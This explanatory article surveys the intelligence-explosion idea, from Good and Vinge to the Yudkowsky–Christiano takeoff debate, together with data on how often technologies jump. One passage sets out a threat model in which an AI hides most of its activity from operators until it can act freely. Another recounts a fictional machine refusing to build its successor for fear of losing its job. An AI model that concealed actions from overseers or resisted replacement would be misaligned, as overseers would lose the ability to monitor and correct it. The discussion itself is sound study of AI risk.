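# The sudden intelligence explosion: a computer that surpasses human intelligence and copies itself

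## What the scenario says and the terms it uses

A sudden intelligence explosion is a hypothetical scenario in which one computer system becomes better than people at designing computer systems, uses that skill to improve itself or its successors, and far surpasses human intelligence within days or months. Most writers trace the idea to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. For decades afterward, the idea appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Economists and AI researchers now study it too, partly because AI companies have begun using AI systems for some of the work of building the next ones.

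### The scenario step by step

The story usually begins in a laboratory, where researchers finish training a new system and find, perhaps only after some days of testing, that it does AI research better than they do. For this to happen, the system must go from below human ability to above it quickly, or its makers must fail to notice while it does. The system only has to be able to do the work of the people who built it, even if it writes poor novels and cannot fold laundry.

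The computer next copies itself. For a present-day AI system, this means copying its weights, the file of numbers that holds what it has learned and that training adjusts little by little. Each new human expert, by contrast, needs decades of upbringing and schooling. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists duplicability among the "enormous" advantages that Bostrom saw in digital minds, along with the ease of editing them and enlarging their memory. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, surveyed mathematical models of growth and concluded that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once mental capital can be copied. Running the copies takes compute, the field's word for computing hardware and the calculations it can perform. The scenario therefore also requires that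 plenty of suitable hardware already exists and that the copies somehow gain access to it.

The copies then work on improving the design. This step assumes that extra minds can speed up AI research, and that most of the research time isn't spent waiting for things like slow experiments or a new chip factory. Bostrom calls the turning point the "crossover." Brundage explains that after this point, the system improves mainly through its own research rather than its developers' efforts.

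Finally, the improved system repeats the process, faster each time. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), quotes a 1996 sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the workers experience time. Once machines of human ability do the work, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. Even an infinite number of these doublings would take only four years in total. Infinite doublings are physically impossible, but a process could follow such a curve for a while before it reached a limit. The assumption is that each round improves the system enough to make the next one possible and takes less time than the last.

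The scenario changes if only some of these assumptions hold. If copying works but the rounds do not get shorter, the result is a very large artificial workforce and fast, fairly steady progress. If the rounds get shorter but hardware is scarce, a few copies may do remarkable research while most of the world's computers run something else.

### Where the argument came from

The use of the word "singularity" in this subject goes back to an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark takes up one sentence and doesn't mention thinking machines. Turing came closer to the scenario in 1951, when he said he expected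 that machine thinking, once begun, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas by Muehlhauser (2012).

Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the text of a lecture he gave at IBM, describes the mechanism. Once people have a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can use it to design a better one. An "explosion" follows, in which people hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it came near a "critical size", in which case the world would go from having no very good machines to having a great many in a very short time. He therefore favored work on simulating intelligence with ordinary general-purpose computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a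 chance to adapt.

The paper of 1965 gives the argument its standard form, which fits into four lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

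Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers and Sandberg both quote the passage without that condition.

The first three lines are hard to dispute because they follow almost entirely from the definition. The fourth is easier to dispute because it changes "could" to "would". Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's wording only implies the repetition, in which a first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. The definition doesn't guarantee that the third is as easy to build as the second. A machine could outdo every human engineer, and each further improvement could still be harder than the one before.

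The definition also doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine. B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, had said on television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since people could make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that a human-level machine would be a poor investment, but he guessed it was fairly probable that whoever could build one could have ultraintelligence for double the price. This guess matters because it puts the superhuman level close to the human level, but Good gave no calculation to support it.

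Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century, but none did. His forecast of its design was much closer. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learned through positive and negative reinforcement and handled ordinary language with ease. He wrote that until such a machine arrived, people and machines working closely together would probably do the best intellectual work.

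Chalmers restated the argument as three premises to make its weak points visible. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of desire to do so.

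Chalmers supports the middle premise with what he calls an extendible method. According to the wiki entry *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, the claim is that people will reach AI by a method they can then improve, and that improving it will produce AI+. Bowden's usual method produces human-level minds in large numbers but offers no obvious way to produce better ones. A computer program that improves with more hardware or more training does offer a way, at least until the improvement runs out.

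The time limits in this version are loose. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he considers "within years" a reasonable guess for the second. A reader can therefore accept every premise and still expect the move from human-level machines to vastly superhuman ones to take decades. The claim that the change would be sudden needs separate support, such as the shrinking rounds in Yudkowsky's sketch or the critical size in Good's lecture.

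### Explosion, singularity and takeoff

The word "singularity" has too many meanings to be much use without a definition. Sandberg counted nine, including accelerating change in general, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and a rate of progress that becomes infinite (he remarks that few if any people find this last one plausible). Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) popularized the word and uses it in several of these senses. Chalmers reserves it for the process that Good described.

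A clearer name for that process is "intelligence explosion". AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, so that years of progress take months or less. Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster and faster but no better. Either could happen without the other, but they reinforce each other, because a faster designer finishes the next design sooner.

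Recursive self-improvement is a wider category than an intelligence explosion. It means AI doing the work of making better AI, which then does that work better still. Ord's very broad definition includes cases where people still do almost all the work, where an AI system builds an entirely new one without changing its own files, and where the gains soon stop. In this sense recursive self-improvement has already begun, since researchers have used AI to find better training algorithms, speed up matrix multiplication, write code for new AI systems and run experiments on them. This does not mean that an explosion has begun, because the feedback may be too weak to cause runaway progress, even if it speeds progress up.

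"Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and most of the argument about takeoff is over how long it would last. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives his three classes of takeoff: slow, lasting decades or centuries; moderate, lasting months or years; and fast, lasting minutes to days. Brundage reports that Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff but held that people should take the other two quite seriously.

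Other writers distinguish between hard and soft takeoffs. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, too short for people to make plans during it, and a soft takeoff lasts years or decades. Many people say "fast takeoff" when they mean a hard one, but the terms are not equivalent, since a three-month takeoff is hard by this definition and only moderate by Bostrom's.

The length of a takeoff determines which responses are possible. In a soft takeoff, a legislature has time to pass a law, watch it fail and amend it, but in a two-day takeoff people can use only what they prepared beforehand. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that even a few years would be too short for long deliberation or for institutions to learn by trial and error.

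### What "waking up" could mean

In popular accounts, the computer often "wakes up", an image that owes much to two works of fiction from the 1960s. In Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein", satellites join the world's telephone exchanges into one network, the network becomes a mind, and telephones everywhere ring at once. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, technicians keep adding hardware to the computer that runs a lunar colony until it becomes a person. Neither plot depends on a machine designing a better machine. Chalmers points to an older story for that idea, John Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932).

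The scenario combines three events that need not happen together. A machine might become conscious, meaning that it has experiences. It might become able to act on its own, completing a long task without a person choosing each step. Or it might pass a threshold of ability, becoming good enough at AI research to keep the research going.

Consciousness plays no part in Good's argument. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a machine could reproduce human behavior and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he shows that the argument doesn't require settling the dispute, because for its purposes he measures intelligence entirely by what a system does. If a machine invents a better training method, the method works equally well whether or not the machine felt anything while inventing it. Whether such machines can suffer is a serious question, which Good raised in 1965,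 but the answer doesn't affect whether they could keep designing better machines.

A takeoff of days requires a machine that can act alone. If a person has to choose and approve every experiment, the loop can run no faster than that person works. The machine does not need wishes of its own to act alone. In the 1959 lecture, people put it to work. Good did mention a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replied that it could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognize it.

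The argument also depends on the threshold of ability above which AI can continue the research without human researchers, rather than only assist them. The hard version of the scenario depends on how sharp this threshold is, which remains an open question. Good's critical size implies a sharp threshold, but the partial automation that Ord describes looks more gradual so far, with AI taking over one portion of the research after another. Vinge put the word "awake" in quotation marks when he listed superhumanly intelligent computers first among the possible causes of the singularity.

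## Vinge on sudden awakening and on the gradual joining of people and machines

The next item on Vinge's list is a large computer network that also "wakes up", but together with its users. The list then turns to people linked so closely to computers that person and machine together may count as superhumanly intelligent, and to people whose brains biologists have improved. Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, drew up the list for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research center. He took both the lone machine and the combinations with people seriously, and was still describing both 25 years later.

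### From human parity to far beyond

In 1993 Vinge expected the event that set off the runaway to surprise even the researchers who caused it. He imagined them saying, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters". In this scenario, every earlier version of the program did nothing of interest, the team changed a few settings, and the next version worked, with no half-intelligent model in between to serve as a warning. Vinge then asked what would happen a month or two later, or a day or two, and said he had only analogies to offer.

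Another passage in the essay makes this picture a little less arbitrary. Vinge expected the software to be tricky and to involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The first program that worked would then run on a machine with power to spare. Vinge doesn't draw that conclusion himself, and he mentions the opposite case, an artificial mind that thinks very slowly on weak hardware, as a far-fetched possibility.

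In 2001, Hafner (2001), in *A Scientist's Art*, profiled Vinge for the New York Times and discussed Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* with him. In the film, a robot boy matches people in intelligence and emotion. Vinge thought the hard part, and the big leap of faith, was making the boy at all, and he saw no evidence of progress toward it. If that ever happened, though, he expected the step from human parity to something much better than human to be very fast, "maybe 36 hours."

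Four years later, in notes for a talk at a conference called Accelerating Change, Vinge (2005) wrote that a hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. People might never agree on when a soft takeoff began or ended. He called a hard takeoff plausible, even likely, and "a Very Bad Thing". He wrote that it might start as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a company's marketing coup (perhaps an accidental one), or at the chaotic climax of a military arms race. He compared its warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought the event would quite possibly be beyond any rational planning.

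In Think:Act Magazine's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), Vinge said a hard takeoff could take up to a few months, so the figure of 100 hours was never a strict limit. He called the speed of the transition perhaps the most dangerous issue of all.

His 2008 essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, describes a research group that has a general theory with many adjustable settings. The group tries one combination after another until an experiment "finally gets things right", and the result transforms the world within hours. The researchers are tweaking parameters, as in his 1993 account, but now they know what they are looking for. Vinge thought this was possible partly because a computer worm had spread so quickly across the internet, and partly because early humans had changed things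 so much faster than other animals.

Gizmodo introduced this passage by saying that the singularity will "probably" be a hard takeoff, though Vinge's own word was "possibility". His confidence is clearer in an interview from March of the same year, which David Orban published after Vinge's death as *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024). Vinge found a takeoff of about a hundred hours very scary. Most of his friends who talked about the singularity thought it terribly unlikely, but he thought it less implausible than they did. He added that he wasn't predicting it, only saying that it was "imaginable", which is weaker than the "likelihood" of 2005. The strongest wording is Brand's. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, he summarized a talk in which Vinge expected AIs to soar beyond human capacity "with shocking suddenness".

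Vinge's figures of 36 hours and 100 hours are guesses about scale. He told his audience that he was reasoning by analogy, and none of these texts contains a calculation.

### Intelligence amplification

Vinge observed in 1993 that people who speak of creating superhuman intelligence usually imagine an AI project. He called the other approach intelligence amplification, or IA, which means reaching superhuman ability by joining people with computers and networks. He considered every improvement in people's ability to find and share information to be, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. By that standard, many engineers were already working on IA without knowing it.

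In Vinge's account, the gradual joining of people and machines begins with ordinary computer use. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test, even without a network connection. The gain comes from dividing the work so that the person and the workstation each do what the other does badly. The person's brain is no better than before.

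Engineers then make the connection closer, so that consulting the machine takes less time and effort. In the IEEE Spectrum essay *Signs of the Singularity*, Vinge imagined a head-up display that uses internet search and mathematical modeling to put information in the wearer's field of view. It would give the wearer "a kind of synthetic intuition" about the surroundings. With a close enough connection, using the computer would be as convenient as remembering something. In a talk for a conference on applied AI, Vinge (2010) borrowed the science fiction writer David Brin's description of the computer as an extra layer of the brain. The computer supplies as much processing power as anyone wants, and the biological part supplies desires and goals.

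The last step is to connect many such people. A team with good enough tools might think better than any of its members, and a network of millions might do better still. The members can use their improved abilities to build the next set of tools, so IA also has a feedback loop, one that still includes people.

In 1993, Vinge suggested projects that a computer science department could start immediately. One was to improve hill-climbing, in which a program looks for the best solution by making small changes and keeping those that help. Such a program can get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Vinge wanted displays and controls that let a person's intuition steer the search. Another project was to improve decision support, software that advises managers and other professionals. He thought existing programs behaved too much like oracles, and he wanted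 the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user. He also asked for ways to use a computer and a network away from a desk, which others were already spending heavily to develop because the idea was so obviously profitable.

He proposed treating a team on a local network as a "combination organism" and writing something like rules of order for it. The software would keep the team focused on its task, give everyone access to the same databases, and separate members' expertise from their egos. He did not recommend this for political meetings, where the automation would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

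The largest project was the internet, as a joint tool of people and machines. Vinge already saw a "group mind" in Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups where computer administrators helped each other solve problems. He thought that without it, the computer systems of the time would have broken down because they were so complex.

He also listed some biological experiments. A direct brain link carrying just 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only pick items from a menu. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and a huge number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding such a channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder, and sticking a grid of receivers into an adult brain "certainly won't do it". So he suggested growing the connection along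 with the brain, at first in animal embryos.

Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was "very likely" a much easier road than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing people. Adding to human abilities should be easier, he reasoned, than finding out what people really are and then building a machine that is all of that. He cited a precedent from biology that he called conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis held that cooperation between organisms drives evolution.

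AI researchers trained large neural networks on enormous numbers of examples, without first finding out what people really are, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had known how to program. That removed much of the disadvantage Vinge saw in pure AI. His argument still holds for the simplest kind of IA, because a person can start using a new AI system on the day it comes out, without surgery or a theory of the brain.

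By 2008 Vinge had sorted the possibilities into five, which he later called trajectories:

- **Artificial intelligence:** people create superhuman intelligence in computers.
- **Intelligence amplification:** a person becomes superhuman through a close connection with a computer.
- **Biomedical:** drugs or other treatments improve the brain itself.
- **Internet:** humanity, with its networks, computers and databases, becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.
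- **Digital Gaia:** the small processors inside everyday objects form a network that amounts to a superhuman being, although no single object does.

People remain active participants in the amplification, biomedical and internet trajectories. Vinge wrote in *Signs of the Singularity* that the singularity would come as some combination of the five trajectories. In an early 2010s interview for the magazine 3:AM, he told Richard Marshall that separating them was mainly useful for discussion.

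### The slow awakening

Vinge describes both machines and combinations of people and machines as waking up, and the awakening isn't always sudden. In 1993 he used the image for single computers, for networks with their users, and for the whole mass of human artifacts. In 2018 he used it again for the pure AI scenario, in which "the machines wake up". But he told Think:Act Magazine that if the internet and its users woke up as a group mind, that "could be the softest of takeoffs". This kind of awakening might be hard even to notice. In 2008 he wrote that the pure internet scenario was the one most likely to leave room for argument about whether the singularity had happened at all.

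Vinge also did not think that having people involved guaranteed a slow change. He thought the internet trajectory was a plausible soft takeoff, but he told Marshall that the other trajectories, including IA, could be hard or soft, perhaps depending on whether they happened during a military arms race.

Vinge preferred a soft takeoff and saw IA as a way to try for one. In his 2005 talk, he reasoned that thousands of researchers were already working on IA, including many who never thought about the singularity, and that it might let them keep up as events approached a runaway. This might not slow the transition, but people could at least think about events and exert some control. The internet would also let very large numbers of thoughtful people watch what was happening and offer advice. Vinge considered humanity as a whole already wiser than any individual, and he trusted it more than any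 elite.

This was a recommendation. Vinge came closest to forecasting the order of events in 1993, when he wrote that the internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else", since it was advancing faster than the other projects on his list. He never settled on one trajectory, so reading either the gradual path or the 36 hours as his prediction goes beyond what he wrote.

Vinge doubted that the gradual path was safe. In 1993 he admitted he had hoped that thinking about intelligence amplification (IA) would turn up some clearly safer approaches, but he was sure only that IA approaches deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Human beings also carry millions of years of evolution in which competition was often deadly, and a mind that engineers built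 from nothing might turn out gentler. In 2005 he called this a valid objection and suggested doing IA research publicly, to offset secret military research, and extending the benefits to as many people as possible. By 2010 he was saying that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly.

In the 2010 talk, Vinge also raised a reason this path might not last. However good the networks become, there are only a few billion people, while machines have, in his phrase, "a lot more headroom". If machines keep improving and people don't, the human share of the combined ability shrinks. Vinge thought people could keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them, but he did not promise that they could keep up with the later ones.

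### How teams of people and machines have done

Chess offers the longest record of people and computers working together. In 1993, when computers could already beat almost all human players, Vinge proposed letting teams of a person and a computer enter tournaments, to see whether they could play better together than either could alone. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, tried a version of this in 1998, when he and the grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match with a computer at each player's side. They tied 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov explained that the machines had removed his advantage in calculating tactics. He also described a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and programs. Grandmasters with strong computers took part, but two American amateurs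 using three computers at once won. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the machines.

For some years, then, Vinge's idea worked, and working with a computer became a skill in its own right. But the programs kept improving, and during the 2010s they became so good that a person who overruled the machine was more likely to spoil a good move than to find a better one. The team had an advantage only while the computer still had weaknesses that a person could spot.

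Experiments outside chess point to the same condition. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 of them in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Combinations typically did worse than the better of the two alone on decision-making tasks, but did relatively better at creating things such as text or images.

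These experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, so their averages are a poor guide to current systems. The split between the two kinds of case is more lasting because it has a simple explanation. A person helps by knowing when to overrule the machine, and someone who is worse at the task than the machine will often overrule it at the wrong moment. If that is right, progress in AI moves one task after another from the first kind, where the person is better at the task, to the second, where the machine is.

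Later studies fit this account but don't settle it. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, doctors who could consult the model GPT-4 diagnosed written cases hardly better than doctors who could not, yet the model alone scored well above the doctors without it. Apparently the doctors didn't know how to use the help or didn't trust it. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2025 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, studied 776 professionals developing product ideas at Procter & Gamble. One person with AI did about as well as a team of two without it, and teams with AI were the most likely to produce the very best ideas. This looks like Vinge's groupware, but the study didn't test an AI working alone, so it can't show how much the people added.

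The most spectacular collaboration so far has the same gap. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of his account. The timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas that he had seen at work in a simplified "toy setting", and he guided the search to the right counterpart in the real problem. Claude then began to leave him "in awe". At one point the argument needed a chain of copies of a certain construction. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected to astonish his colleagues.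 He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", by which point the work had moved into a part of mathematics he had not mastered.

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof required extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and that current AI could not have found it alone. A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage is less sure how much Alpöge mattered. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) writes that Alpöge has perhaps been better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI, but that this must be partly skill and partly access to better models and more computing power.

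Only part of the comparison that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone made is available here. Mathematicians without AI did not succeed in 167 years, so the combination clearly beat people alone. Nobody has reported giving the same model the same problem for the same six weeks without Alpöge, or with a less gifted partner. Marcus is right that a person chose the direction, but his further claim that the machine could not have managed alone remains untested. Alpöge's own account suggests that the human contribution was greatest at the beginning of the project and the machine's at the end.

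Vinge happened to pick this theorem to illustrate what successful amplification would feel like. He told Marshall that you might wake up one morning with a proof of the Riemann conjecture that seemed as obvious as balancing your checkbook had a few weeks earlier. The real proof, which was obvious to nobody, consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Computers needed about a day to confirm the proof, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed without an error. He also began a guide for human readers, with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still depended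 on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

People may yet come to understand the proof. Alpöge expects the argument to become massively simpler, and a much shorter version, of about 76,000 lines, appeared within five days. But Alpöge released his proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it, while Vinge's amplified mathematician would have understood the proof on finding it.

The collaboration also came as a surprise, which people tend to associate with a sudden awakening. In July, forecasters on the site Metaculus predicted a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they predicted one around 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters there don't keep their predictions up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but not close to 2026.

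## Whether a machine could pass the human level without warning

A machine can surprise people in two ways. Its abilities may jump, so that even someone who tested it every week would have had no warning, or they may grow steadily while people test the wrong things. Vinge's imagined researchers, whose earlier models were all "catatonic", experience a jump, and more testing would not have helped them much. When abilities grow steadily, more testing could reveal the growth long before a machine reached the human level.

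### Reasons to expect a jump

The best-known argument for a jump compares humans with chimpanzees. In his 2005 talk, Vinge suggested that the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom was perhaps a closer parallel to the arrival of superhuman intelligence than the printing press, agriculture or fire. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the genetic difference is small, but only humans build nuclear power stations. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* lists this comparison among Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking a hard takeoff more likely than a soft one.

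Yudkowsky explained his reasoning in a 2021 online debate about takeoff with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. Natural selection adds genes, but not very many. It favored early humans who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the resulting brain could also handle chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. A fairly small change must therefore have added many abilities at once. If AI designers came across a similar change, their system might get better at nearly everything, including AI research, in one step.

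The comparison mixes the effect of a better brain with the effect of accumulated knowledge. People with modern brains lived for a couple of hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and an engineer relies on much that earlier people discovered and taught. Yudkowsky acknowledges that some of the gain needed no new brain. But AI systems already learn from humanity's written record, so they already have much of the gain that comes from accumulated knowledge.

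A jump could also come from adding the last missing part to a system. Yudkowsky points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor started up in Chicago in 1942, the pile was almost critical but could not yet sustain a chain reaction. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew a little more slowly. Similarly, an AI system built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. Yudkowsky's example from AI is AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016. He says it added little to existing techniques, yet broke the trend in how well computers played. The blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes the extreme case, in which a single insight turns a pattern matcher into a true intelligence.

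Yudkowsky has also argued that the human range is narrow. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, a dull person and Albert Einstein are almost at the same point, although people tend to think of them as far apart. A machine would therefore spend a long time below human level and then pass everyone quickly, even if it improved at a constant rate.

Chess is a counterexample. In 1967 the program Mac Hack became the first to beat a person in a tournament, but no computer beat the world champion in a match until thirty years later. The human range in chess was wide enough that people could watch machines cross it. It is hard to know in advance whether AI research is more like chess or Yudkowsky's scale.

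### Reasons to expect a worse version first

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world, with economic and military effects almost as large. The upheaval would be obvious to everyone before the better version arrived.

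In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano made this testable. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. Doubling in four years is growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate. He calls this a "slow takeoff", but *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of his position, notes that it is still much faster than in any mainstream view. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

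Christiano considered the chimpanzee comparison the best argument against his view, but still a weak one. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for the ability to make scientific progress, so their lack of it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to build an AI with some of that ability. AI developers do select for usefulness at every stage. Christiano therefore thought that an AI at the chimpanzee stage would look nothing like a chimpanzee, and that in the world of 2018 it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage. He gave a similar answer to people who expect a jump once AI improves itself or developers train a much bigger model. Before then, a worse AI would have been improving itself more slowly, and someone would have trained a worse model.

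Yudkowsky agrees that a worse version comes first but says it need not have a large effect. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything would be free to act. A small gain in ability would then cause a large change in behavior. Regulation can also limit the effect of earlier versions. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if trials and approvals take most of the time. Yudkowsky therefore expects the economy to grow at about its normal rate until an AI powerful enough to bypass such obstacles ends the world as people know it. If he is right, Christiano's test would give no warning.

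Yudkowsky replies to the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution has shown that a small change can produce very wide abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano has explained why AI might progress more smoothly, but has not shown that it will. Yudkowsky does concede that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends somewhat more toward smooth progress.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, objects to the idea that people could build such a machine by accident. In his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, he wrote that superintelligent machines would not surprise anyone, because engineers would develop them over a long time. Less intelligent and less hostile machines would come first, and people would adjust the machines and the world around them along the way.

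Brooks is right about the machine as a whole, since nobody trains a leading AI model by accident. His argument is weaker for individual abilities, because these come out of training and developers find out what the model can do by testing it afterward. The model can turn out to have abilities they didn't expect.

Events since that debate support Christiano's view of which systems would come first. General-purpose systems that were worse than people at most jobs arrived first, and they were useful enough to attract enormous numbers of users. Yudkowsky's doubts about their economic effects have also held up. AI can now help prove a famous theorem, but the world economy is nowhere near doubling in four years.

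### How often technologies have jumped

*Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts (2015, updated until 2020), looked for jumps in the history of technology. It took measures such as the longest bridge span or the fastest Atlantic crossing, worked out how quickly each had been improving, and calculated how many years early each new advance had come. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Only five years have passed, so the advance came 95 years early.

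The group counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump, and 15 had a large one. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust.

These figures overstate how often technologies jump. AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, and its researchers mostly studied the ones that looked likely to qualify. They regard the rate they found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

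Ten events caused all of the large, robust jumps. They include an Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nuclear weapons, which Christiano had named as the biggest exception to his argument. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They drew on a newly discovered source of energy, required a critical mass of material, and followed a sudden, huge investment.

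The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a different sort of jump. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the ocean, so ships held the record for the fastest crossing. When aircraft finally had the range, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone following both the speed and the range of aircraft could have predicted this. The jump in speed with intercontinental missiles was predictable too, because a missile had to be very fast to travel that far.

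These cases support Yudkowsky's claim that steady technical progress can have sudden effects, but they also show that people who watch the right measure can have plenty of warning. Other findings are closer to Christiano's view. Jumps were much more common in features such as the size of a ship than in measures of how well a technology did its main job. The SS *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War shot shells 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Nuclear weapons brought the most dramatic jump in power per pound, but Grace also found that they were not clearly a cheaper way to make an explosion.

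A jump can also be the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward, even if people have some time to react to the jump itself.

The study included two trends in AI, and neither jumped ten years ahead of its trend line. Chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that made image recognition much more accurate in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, although that trend was very short.

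The study's ten-year threshold is too high to settle the question for AI, however, because a much smaller jump could still leave people very little time. By one measure, described below, AI abilities now double every 3.6 months. At that rate, a jump equal to one year of progress would multiply them by ten, and a ten-year jump would be more than thirty doublings.

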